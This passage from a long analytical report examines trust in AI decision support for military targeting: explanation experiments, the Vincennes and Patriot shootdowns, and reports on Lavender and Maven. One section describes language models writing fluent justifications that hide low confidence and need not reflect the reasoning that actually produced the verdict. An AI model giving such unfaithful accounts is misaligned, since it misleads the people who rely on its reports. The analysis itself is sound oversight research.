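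But she cannot tell from the inputs how heavily the system weighed the radio message, whether it would have recommended the strike without that message, or how often it is wrong about buildings like this one. If the recommendation is wrong, she will not know which later recommendations share the fault. Source data help her judge one target, but knowing how the system calculates its recommendations, or having a good test record for it, would help her decide where to use it at all.

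Source data could also narrow the gap between participants' estimates for human and machine nominations without changing their opinion of the machine. Suppose a participant gives a target an 80 per cent chance of being real if a human officer nominates it and 60 per cent if the DSS does. She then sees three items of source data that, together, are twenty times as likely to turn up at a real target as elsewhere. If she treats them as new evidence, Bayes' rule raises her estimates to about 99 and 97 per cent. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about two because the items count for much more than who or what nominated the target.

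However, these items may not be new evidence. The DSS presumably used them to make its recommendation, so its 60 per cent already includes them. A participant who adds them again counts them twice and becomes far too confident. The same happens with a human officer's nomination if the officer relied on the same items. Seeing the data should change the participant's estimate only if she learns something the recommendation did not take into account, for instance that the key photograph is a month old.

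How the software selects the items also matters. Suppose the system holds twenty pieces of information about an ordinary house, and each has a 20 per cent chance of looking suspicious by accident. If the screen shows three pieces at random, all three will look suspicious less than 1 per cent of the time. If it shows the three most suspicious pieces, that rises to about 79 per cent, which is the chance that at least three of the twenty look suspicious. The commander sees the same display in both cases, so she would need to know how the software selected the items and how many it left out.

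One remedy would be to show the evidence against a recommendation as well. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal called "evaluative AI", in which the system sets out the evidence for and against each possibility instead of recommending one. For a suspected headquarters, the screen would show the radio traffic alongside signs of a family home, such as washing on the line and children's bicycles.

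### Better judgement or more approval

Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias, but comparing human and machine sources cannot rule it out, because participants could have approved far too many wrong nominations from the DSS and even more from human officers.

For the same reason, closing the gap is not necessarily an improvement. The extra information may have raised approval of the DSS's nominations, lowered approval of the officers', or both. The abstract also claims that the features promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of recommendations. People can think harder and still reach the wrong answer, so whether their judgments improved needs a separate test.

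A test would have to include recommendations that the researchers know to be wrong. The following illustration uses 100 recommendations, 70 right and 30 wrong:

| Display | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Total approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 45 | 15 | 60 | 60 |
| With explanation, judgement improves | 65 | 5 | 70 | 90 |
| With explanation, approval rises | 50 | 20 | 70 | 60 |

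Both explanations raise approval from 60 to 70, but the first prevents ten wrong strikes and the second causes five more. An experiment that records only approval would miss this difference, and a supplier could present either explanation as proof that explanation builds trust.

Such a test is difficult with realistic strike scenarios because experts may disagree about whether an attack would be lawful or wise. Researchers could instead use past cases in which later evidence established what was at the target, or invent cases and plant a specific error, such as an outdated photograph. They could then count how often participants found the error with and without the source data. They would also need a group that received the data without a recommendation, to find out whether participants would do as well without the DSS.

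### Experiments with known right answers

Warren and colleagues ran such an experiment on a civilian task. They recruited 208 participants online and showed each of them eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI system rated each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. It was wrong on half of the claims. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or ask for more research. All of them could open the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict.

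One group also received a written explanation of the verdict, another received an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third received only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage.

| | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |
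| Helpfulness of explanation (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

Participants rated both kinds of written explanation as more helpful than the restatement, but the differences in how often they used the AI's verdicts could have been due to chance. Participants who received an explanation were much less likely to open all the documents. This did no measurable harm here, perhaps because most people still opened at least one. In a headquarters where staff already check little, the same drop in checking could do harm.

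The certainty percentage also influenced participants. The researchers balanced the eight claims so that the AI was wrong equally often at high and at low certainty, so the percentage did not indicate which verdicts were correct. Participants still used 62.6 per cent of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5 per cent of the low-certainty ones. They had no way of knowing that the percentage was uninformative. An officer who sees a score of 0.91 has the same problem if nobody has compared the system's scores with outcomes.

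Participants named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else (67.8 per cent of the time), and the paper concludes that access to evidence helped them judge the AI. The experiment cannot establish this, though it is plausible, because every group had the documents. The results on trust are also hard to interpret. Across all participants, trust in the AI correlated positively with use of its verdicts (0.43), but the paper reports negative correlations within each of the three groups. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, it is very unlikely that both results are right, and one set of figures probably has the wrong sign.

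The placement of evidence seems to affect whether people read it. About two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on links to outside sources only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. Officers may therefore check a drone clip more often if it appears beside the recommendation on the targeting screen than if they have to log in to another system to see it.

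The researchers had also tried the task on a few people without a time limit. These people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers added the limit and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict. An officer with an hour to spare might do the same as these people. The AI's recommendation matters most when she has too little time to read the material it is based on.

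Participants wanted to know the documents' sources, which the researchers had hidden. Some guessed the source from the style, and some trusted documents more because they contained statistics. Similarly, an intelligence report of 37 vehicles may seem better founded than a report of "several dozen", even if both come from the same informant watching from the same place.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a small benefit from explanations, but only when the advice was correct. Participants followed correct advice 69.9 per cent of the time without an explanation and 74.6 per cent with one. They overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

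If those percentages held for a targeting system, the benefit would depend on how often the system was right. If 80 of every 100 recommendations were right, explanations would lead users to follow about 4 more right ones and 0.5 more wrong ones. If only 20 were right, users would follow about 1 more right one and 2 more wrong ones. An explanation that mostly makes users more likely to agree with the system is useful while the system works well and harmful once it has begun to fail, for instance because the enemy has changed its decoys.

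The same experiment tested advice in separate parts, one for each type of data, instead of a single combined verdict. The separate advice measurably reduced how often participants overrode wrong recommendations. Fusion software might be opened up in a similar way, by telling an officer separately what the video and the radio signals suggest. The result shows that revealing more of a system's workings can make its mistakes harder for users to reject.

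### When explanations increase misplaced trust

Human-factors researchers use "agent transparency" to mean how much an interface shows about what a system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. More transparency should help users decide when to rely on a system, but should also take more of their time and attention. The evidence on whether it helps is mixed.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies, many of them in medicine, with 19,774 participants in total. It concludes that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often do not make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical, too demanding or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

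This is partly because people may not use an explanation to check anything. Some trust a system more after receiving any explanation at all, and longer explanations seem more plausible. Vered and colleagues, whose work the review covers, argue that users may take an explanation as an endorsement of the system. An officer who sees four paragraphs of reasons under a recommendation about a building may reasonably conclude that the software was carefully made, but that isn't evidence about the building.

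The studies conflict over how much detail is best. Cecil and colleagues, who studied personnel selection, found that complex explanations were harder to process. Jacobs and colleagues, in an experiment on prescribing antidepressants, found that overly simple explanations were particularly misleading when the AI was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who used mazes, argue that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, because people weigh the effort of using an explanation against its benefit. An easy explanation is most useful when the task is hard.

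By that reasoning, a good explanation makes a mistake easier to find. A marked frame of drone video lets an officer check in seconds whether there is a launcher under the trees. Checking a list of forty weighted factors would take her longer than watching the whole clip, so she will probably skip the list or trust it without checking.

Reviewers have limited time to use even good explanations. In the earlier example, ten reviewers handle 1,000 items in a 12-hour shift, which leaves 7.2 minutes per item. Opening three source records for two minutes each leaves just over a minute for everything else. By comparison, participants in the study by Warren and colleagues spent almost four minutes per claim on average, including the instructions and questionnaires.

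Summaries save time but can reduce checking. In Kupfer and colleagues' study of hiring decisions, people who saw one overall matching score for each candidate checked less than people who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. The quality of the two groups' decisions did not differ significantly. Telling people that the system could make mistakes led them to check more, but making them responsible for the outcome had no significant effect. The finding about responsibility casts some doubt on policies that rely on naming an accountable officer, although participants in a hiring experiment do not face the possibility of a court martial.

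Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, for example by having them decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. It reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than simple explanations did, but users preferred the simple explanations because they were less work. An armed force that chose software by asking operators which display they liked would probably choose one that did less to prevent this reliance.

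According to Romeo and Conti, people who decide before seeing the AI's answer can become complacent when it agrees with them, since agreement feels like confirmation. But it confirms nothing if the AI has made the same error. If an analyst and a classifier both mistake a water tanker for a fuel tanker in the same blurred image, their agreement adds no evidence that the tanker carries fuel.

Explanations also accompany only what the system has flagged, so they do little to prevent errors of omission. If targeting software misses a clinic beside the target, it will not display an explanation about the clinic. One study of radiologists in the review found that experience reduced errors of commission, but errors of omission were similar for novices and experts.

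The review probably overstates how often explanations backfire. Romeo and Conti searched for studies that mentioned automation bias, over-reliance or cognitive bias, and excluded studies of trust calibration that did not address automation bias, so they may have missed cases in which explanations simply helped. They also doubt that risk has much effect on automation bias, citing a defence study with 40 participants, whereas expected civilian harm clearly mattered in the Israeli experiment. These findings are compatible if danger makes people warier of machines but no better at spotting a particular mistake.

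### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can add a written justification to any recommendation in seconds. The reasons it gives may be true, relevant and well put without describing how the model reached its answer, a problem that source data do not have. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes that process.

In one example from their materials, Warren and colleagues had a language model judge a claim that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The model judged the claim false with a certainty of 31 per cent, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it had assigned to "true" and "false". They separately instructed the model to explain its verdict by referring to the evidence. The explanation contains no sign of doubt. It lists three points against the claim and concludes that the evidence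 confirms turbines produce more energy than their construction requires.

This text is a good argument for the verdict, which is what the model was instructed to write. The model also wrote such arguments for its wrong verdicts. A participant who read only the explanation would have had no reason to suspect that the model's confidence was so low.

The other explanation of the same verdict was based on the passages that had most influenced the model's certainty. One was a headline stating that a professor had *not* said a windmill would "never generate" the energy invested in it. The model counted the whole headline as evidence against the claim, but also counted the words "never generate" as evidence for it. That looks like a fault, and the fluent explanation did not show it. Engineers would want to know about it, and so would a commander whose software reads intercepted messages, because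 the software could similarly count part of "we are not moving the rockets tonight" as evidence that the rockets are being moved.

Yet participants who received this second type of explanation were not significantly better at rejecting wrong verdicts than the other groups. Some found it contradictory and confusing. The contradictions may have accurately reflected how the model handled the evidence, but the explanation did not tell participants what to do about the claim. If a headquarters let its staff choose, they would probably pick the fluent version.

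How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on how the commander uses the explanation. If the software recommends striking a building because of a radio mast on the roof, she can send a drone to look for the mast. If it is there and belongs to the enemy, she has evidence about this building, whatever actually drove the recommendation. But suppose the recommendation was based on the number of phones inside, and she concludes from the explanation that the software is good at finding radio masts. She may then trust it in a district full of apartment blocks, where it will flag crowded homes and give a plausible reason for each.

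Asking the model follow-up questions will not necessarily reveal whether its stated reason affected the recommendation, because its answers are the same kind of text as the original explanation. Testers can learn more by changing the inputs. If the system cites a mast as its reason for recommending a strike, they can delete the mast from the data and run the system again. If it still recommends the strike with the same score, the mast probably did not decide the matter, though the remaining evidence might have been enough by itself. Repeating this over several hundred past recommendations would give an estimate of how often the stated reason makes any difference. A commander has no time for this during an operation, so someone would have to do it beforehand and again after each update.

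## Investigated failures of automated air defence

After a strike based on an AI recommendation, outsiders can rarely establish what was on the screen, what the staff believed and what was at the target. Failures of older air defence systems are better documented. When a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, investigators had recordings of the ship's radar data and of many of the buttons its crew pressed. When a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, a board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. Neither system used machine learning, but both crews had only minutes to decide whether to act on information they could not fully check.

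### What Aegis displayed about Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran used for civilian and military flights. About seven minutes after its radar detected the aircraft, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis system combined radar, computers, displays and weapons control. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the radar operators could not tell how large an aircraft was. Their main clue to its identity was IFF (identification friend or foe), equipment that sends a radio query to an aircraft and receives a coded reply. The airliner replied throughout with code 6760 in Mode III, which any aircraft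 can use. Aegis recorded this code and the airliner's steady climb.

The crew of the USS Vincennes had no civilian identification to override, only data that fitted a departing airliner better than an attacking fighter. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. An operator labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy" because a standing order required that label for every track that originated in Iran. Some recent papers, including the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues, state that the crew rejected a correct identification, but the investigation does not support this.

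The wrong identification came from the identification supervisor misreading his equipment. About three minutes after the airliner took off, he reported a Mode II reply with code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. He had read the code on a separate indicator that did not automatically follow the aircraft he had selected. For almost 90 seconds, the indicator stayed pointed at the area around Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew towards the ship. Investigators thought it had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, but they could not verify the source. Another operator then tagged the track "F-14" on a large shared display.

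In the last half-minute before the decision to fire, the tactical information coordinator, who passed air reports to the captain's team, began reporting that the aircraft was descending. His own console would have shown it climbing. The ship's later report of the engagement repeated these errors:

| | Aegis recording at missile launch | Ship's later report |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
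| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF replies | Mode III only, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |

The investigators could not fully explain the reports of a descent. The coordinator may have confused altitude with range, which really was decreasing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he already believes. One man remembered 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

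### How the captain judged the threat

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible air threat and deciding to fire. For most of that time he concentrated on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and when the ship turned sharply at 30 knots to aim the other, books and loose equipment flew around the operations room.

Rogers left the air picture to his best air defence officer, who told the regional task force commander that an F-14 was approaching and that the crew intended to fire at 20 nautical miles (37 km). The task force commander agreed, provided the crew warned the aircraft first. His approval was a weak second check because he had no usable live data and relied on reports from the Vincennes.

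Rogers held his fire when the airliner was 20 nautical miles away, partly because his crew had not detected the radar signals that an F-14 might emit. But his defensive missiles became less effective inside ten nautical miles, and an Iranian Maverick missile could reach his ship from 13. The ship launched its missiles when the airliner was ten nautical miles away.

The investigation lists 16 reasons that Rogers recalled for his decision. Several applied equally well to an airliner. The aircraft was flying towards the Vincennes, for example, but the ship was within about a mile of the centre line of the airway from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. The aircraft did not answer warnings, but its pilots were busy with take-off and probably not listening to the distress frequency. Observations that are equally likely with an airliner and a fighter should not change the estimate of which it is, however many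 there are. Two other reasons, the Mode II code and the descent, pointed more clearly to a fighter, but both were wrong.

Rogers might also have asked how often each kind of aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas. Ten civilian flights were scheduled that Sunday, at six departure times, while F-14s had flown one patrol a day over the previous eight days. But American commanders had warned of increased Iranian activity over the Fourth of July weekend. The ships' recent experience also pointed towards military aircraft. Of the 150 challenges American ships had issued in the previous month, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial flights. That record reflects which aircraft the ships chose to challenge, so it is weak evidence of which aircraft were in the air.

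One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label. Aboard the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, two men recalled deciding it was a civilian flight and telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember being told. The captain of the Sides thought the aircraft was no threat to his ship. He had less to fear than Rogers because the airliner was going to pass the Sides instead of flying straight at it.

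### Errors by the machine, the crew and the command

The investigators concluded that Aegis had functioned as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only its data. To that extent, the story that the crew overrode the machine is true. But the system's design contributed to the mistakes. The large displays could not show altitude in real time, so the captain's advisers had to look at small readouts on their own consoles. The separate IFF indicator could also make a reply from the airport look like one from an aircraft already over the Gulf.

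The supervisor did not understand his equipment well enough to realise that his indicator was still pointed at the airport. An inexperienced officer at the main air defence desk also struggled with the controls. In the recordings, a sailor requests a missile guidance radar more than 20 times, but the console kept rejecting the requests because the officer had not completed the authorisation sequence.

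The captain's air defence officer made a different mistake. He had an altitude readout in front of him but did not check the reports of a descent against it. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He relied on what colleagues told him about the system's output, rather than on the output itself or his own judgement, so neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion describes his mistake well. Three other men supported the report of a descent, but it is unclear whether any of them had reached that conclusion independently.

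Other weaknesses dated from before the airliner took off:

- Rogers had moved his best air defence officer into a post that also required him to report by radio on both the air and the sea battle. This left the inexperienced officer at the main desk and removed a check on reports to the captain.
- The task force had first sent its ships a schedule of commercial flights only five days earlier.
- Each ship had one radio suitable for talking to civilian air traffic control, which the crew kept on the distress frequency. Changing its preset frequencies could take an hour or more.
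- The Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for the open ocean, where crews have more time and meet fewer airliners.

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about which errors had mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was probably not decisive. He did not consider the F-14 label critical either, because without it the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the standing order did more harm than the misread screens. It meant that every aircraft from Iran was presumed hostile, and it left Rogers less than four minutes to find evidence that this one was harmless.

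### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot is a ground-based air and missile defence system whose computer classifies the objects on its radar. On 22 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. In April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

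The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that the Patriot computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the display indicated a missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, received no reply and fired in self-defence. They had about one minute to decide, and they complied with their rules of engagement.

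The computer applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria were too broad. They covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria make it less likely that a real missile goes undetected, but covering missiles the enemy does not have puts more friendly aircraft at risk without giving the battery extra protection. In an invented example, 5,000 friendly flights pass a battery, one in 1,000 of them meets the criteria, and the enemy fires one missile that also meets them. The display will show six missiles, five of which are friendly aircraft. If tighter criteria still catch the enemy's missile but only one friendly flight in 5,000 meets them, the display will show two missiles, one of which is a friendly aircraft.

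A working IFF system would have prevented the attack. The Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a failed power supply, which might not have triggered a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The board concluded only that the missing codes made the accident more likely. If the Tornado's IFF set had lost all power, it might not have responded in either mode.

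The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It describes the battery's operation as "autonomous", meaning that the battery was working on its own, but the soldiers made the decision to fire. Patriot therefore acted much like a decision support system, proposing a classification that people acted on.

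The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms or threats specific to Iraq. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, the aircraft's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it, but waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a missile. The crew's decision does not clearly demonstrate automation bias, because nothing on their screen contradicted the classification. They trusted the system as they had been trained to, but that trust was poorly calibrated for airspace with many friendly aircraft.

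Commanders could have reduced the risk beforehand. The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft did not account for the Patriots' positions and likely arcs of fire. Pilots had procedures for flying without IFF, but could use them only if they knew it had failed. The board also counted the rules of engagement as a contributory factor, because they were not robust enough to prevent a self-defence attack on a misclassified aircraft. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

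The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined the Patriot incidents together. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy, meaning that the machines played too large a part in choosing targets. The panel also criticised poor identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. These findings do not establish how much each factor contributed to White's death.

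According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never received a robust fix. The Patriot losses therefore resulted partly from a failure to act on a known hazard. Commanders could have narrowed the conditions for firing or required another source of identification before the war, whereas the crew that fired on the Tornado had one minute to act.

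### Changes to equipment, rules and trust

After the 1988 shootdown, the Pentagon announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the Aegis displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The investigators had recommended showing altitude on the large displays and making the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft. They also wanted exercises in which some approaching drones behaved like airliners. Crist promised to correct the order that treated every track from Iran as an enemy. Nobody faced disciplinary action. In a memorandum that the US Department of Defense released with the investigation, the Defense Secretary told Crist to withdraw an administrative censure.

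Officials kept their confidence in Aegis largely because the investigators found its data accurate. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that Navy leaders feared the accident would damage the system's reputation, and that the blame then fell on the operators. Crowe still supported sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf, mainly to defend against Iranian Silkworm missiles.

The recordings also corrected the Pentagon's public account. Crowe first said that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts. The ship had mistakenly reported a speed of 445 knots, or about 512 miles per hour. The recordings justified trust in the radar data, but not in the displays, which had allowed a trained crew to make so many mistakes.

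After the Tornado accident, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. Both measures would make it less likely that a friendly aircraft failed to reply without its crew knowing. But the British could not narrow the Patriot's criteria themselves, so RAF crews had to trust the Americans to do it. The British sent their report to the American investigators and asked British liaison officers to follow up.

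Aircrew who fly near an air defence system need to trust it as much as its operators do. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that an American fighter bombed a Patriot radar that had mistakenly tracked it. Better identification friend or foe (IFF) might reassure such a pilot more than the Defense Science Board's proposal to give operators a larger role. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado already had the final decision, but they lacked the time and information to make it well.

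Neither the American nor the British inquiry reports how much crews trusted these systems before and after the accidents. The armed forces kept using both systems, but this is evidence of reliance rather than trust.

### The limits of accident inquiries

Investigators study accidents, so their cases cannot show how often trust in a system is mistaken. Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system* reports that Patriot also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. If those nine missiles and the two friendly aircraft were its only targets, nearly one in five targets was friendly. The error rate would be tiny if measured against all the coalition flights that Patriots left alone. No inquiry examined the occasions when a crew rightly trusted a classification or noticed a false one in time.

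Hindsight also affects which decisions look reckless. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked another American warship, the USS Stark, in the Gulf. The United States then clarified its rules of engagement to emphasise that commanders did not have to wait to be attacked before firing. Rogers had the Stark in mind when he fired at the airliner. The lesson of the Stark, that waiting was dangerous, may therefore have contributed to his decision to fire when waiting would have saved 290 lives.

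The investigators were not independent either. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Vincennes inquiry, worked for Crist at Central Command, which oversaw the task force that had issued the standing order. He found no negligence by any American involved, and Crowe mainly blamed Iran. Fogarty's detailed evidence is still valuable, partly because much of it embarrasses the Navy. But his recordings did not capture what the captain and his two main advisers did at their consoles, so they show what information these men could have called up but not what they looked at.

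Finally, engineers had written the rules that these systems followed, so the British board could read the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, see that they were too broad and recommend tighter ones. If a machine-learning classifier had made the same mistake, there might have been no such rule to read. Investigators could have rerun the recorded flight with changed inputs, but only if they had the exact version of the software that was running that night. Without it, their only evidence of the classifier's mistake might have been the symbol shown on the screen.

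## Reports from targeting operations since 2023

Investigators of the older air defence accidents had recordings and witness statements. For strikes planned with newer AI systems, the public mostly depends on journalists and their anonymous sources, military spokespeople, and groups that count civilian deaths. Their accounts describe decisions made in real wars, which no experiment can reproduce, but can seldom establish why an officer approved a target. An officer who approved one within seconds may have trusted the software, but she may also have had orders to work quickly or superiors who tolerated mistakes.

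### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The best-known of these reports, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), describes software of that name that scored people in Gaza as suspected militants. +972 Magazine and Local Call published the report. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets, according to the text that Progressive Hub republished.

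Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many of a set of characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list reportedly included as many as 37,000 people at one point. Fortune (2024) summarised these claims but could not verify them. It adds that the dataset included some Palestinian civil defence workers. If the software learned from their records, it may have treated the habits of rescue workers as signs of militancy.

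Israeli intelligence reportedly knew that Lavender was only 90 per cent accurate in identifying militants. If that figure held for all 37,000 people Lavender listed, about 3,700 of them were not militants.

Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the software had selected someone or to examine the raw intelligence, according to a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and described spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was male. At that speed, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about 17 twelve-hour days.

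An officer who approved names knowing the error rate was not necessarily showing automation bias, because she may not have overestimated the system. She may have expected about one name in ten to be wrong and approved them all anyway. Her trust would then have been well calibrated, and the harm would have come from her army's willingness to accept that many mistakes.

The officers' stated reasons for checking so briefly support this reading. According to Fortune's summary, they said the list was very long and most of the people on it were of low importance. Neither reason is evidence that Lavender was right about a particular man.

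Common Dreams quotes another source, whom +972 calls B., as saying that a person had to verify a target "for just a few seconds", but also that officers had done checks "at first". The officers may have come to trust Lavender with experience. If the early checks kept confirming what the software had found, they had some reason to stop. But if they stopped because new names arrived faster than they could check them, they came to rely on Lavender more without trusting it more.

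The Israeli military has confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI, but it maintains that the output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military's statement did not deny that Lavender exists.

In both accounts, a person formally made each decision, even if she approved the name after 20 seconds. The accounts disagree about what she considered before approving it. If analysts treated Lavender's output as advice and investigated each person themselves, they would have removed many of its mistakes, and the error rate of the strikes could have been well below 10 per cent. If they checked only that the target was male, they would have removed hardly any mistakes.

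The sources may not be typical. Officers who speak to a journalist about a secret programme are probably more troubled by it than colleagues who stay silent, and six officers cannot know how every unit used the software. They know first-hand what their superiors told them to do and how long they spent on each name, but they know less about how often the army as a whole killed the wrong person.

### Rules that the reviewing officers did not set

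Officers reviewing names in Gaza did not control much of what determined the outcome, including the score above which a person became a target. Lowering that score adds names to the list, and these are likely to be less reliable identifications than the rest.

In a hypothetical example, a high cut-off produces a list of 20,000 names, of which 4 per cent are wrong. Commanders want more targets, so they lower the cut-off until the list has 37,000 names, of which 10 per cent are wrong. The number of wrong names rises from 800 to 3,700, which means that 2,900 of the 17,000 added names, or about 17 per cent, are wrong. An officer who reviews the added names and believes that the system is right nine times in ten is too confident, even though the software has not changed and that figure is correct for the whole list.

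Commanders also decided how to use the names Lavender produced. The Conversation summarises +972's reports on two related systems. Habsora (the Gospel) identifies buildings that militants may be using. According to the reports, it generates targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Where's Daddy? monitors people whom Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families.

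Attacking people at home makes Lavender's mistakes deadlier, because a strike on the wrong man can also kill his wife and children. People chose to attack this way and decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. Abraham's report describes the army's policy on casualties as permissive. A cautious force could have used the same list to decide whom to watch. Reckless use of a list that analysts compiled by hand could also have done great harm.

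If these rules mattered most, the relevant trust is that of the senior commanders who authorised the lists. The officers below them may have approved names because they were allowed to and had a great many to get through. Explaining each score better would then have changed little, since the army did not require anyone to read the reasons.

But the officers may also have trusted Lavender too much. Although the army did not require a thorough check, an officer who seriously doubted Lavender could have spent longer on some names if her superiors let her fall behind. Most officers apparently did not, perhaps because of trust, fatigue, fear or indifference.

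### The Maven Smart System

American officers use a broader system. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to targeting and logistics, and Palantir later replaced Google as its main partner. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the programme, told Hendrix (2026) in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that every US combatant command now uses the resulting Maven Smart System. The US deputy secretary of defense decided in 2026 to make it a programme of record, which secures its place across the armed forces.

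In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson compares the display to Google Earth for war. White dots on a map carry information such as an object's elevation, coordinates and identity, and whether it is friend or foe. A commander can take in the map much faster than a stack of reports, but dots of very different quality may look alike. If one dot comes from this morning's drone video and another from a ten-year-old database entry, the commander needs to see the difference before deciding how far to rely on either.

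The system's design also changed who handles intelligence before a commander acts on it. According to Manson, Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran Project Maven day to day, wanted to bypass the intelligence bureaucracy and deliver AI straight to operations. He had seen American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan fail to get basic records about roadside bombs to the people who needed them. His solution removed delays that could get soldiers killed, but it may also have removed some of the people who would have asked how old a report was.

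The 18th Airborne Corps, a large US Army formation, first showed Manson the Maven Smart System around 2023, in an unclassified demonstration. She has described a targeter who at first doubted the software's suggestions but came to accept them one after another, with little insight into why it had flagged each item.

This is the closest the American reports come to showing trust develop in one person. Whether his acceptance was sensible depends on what happened in between. If he checked his first 200 suggestions against drone video and found 190 of them right, he had good evidence for trusting suggestions of the same kind. If he only got used to the display, he became more confident without learning more about the system's errors. One man's experience also cannot show how most targeters behave, though B. similarly said that officers in Gaza did checks at first.

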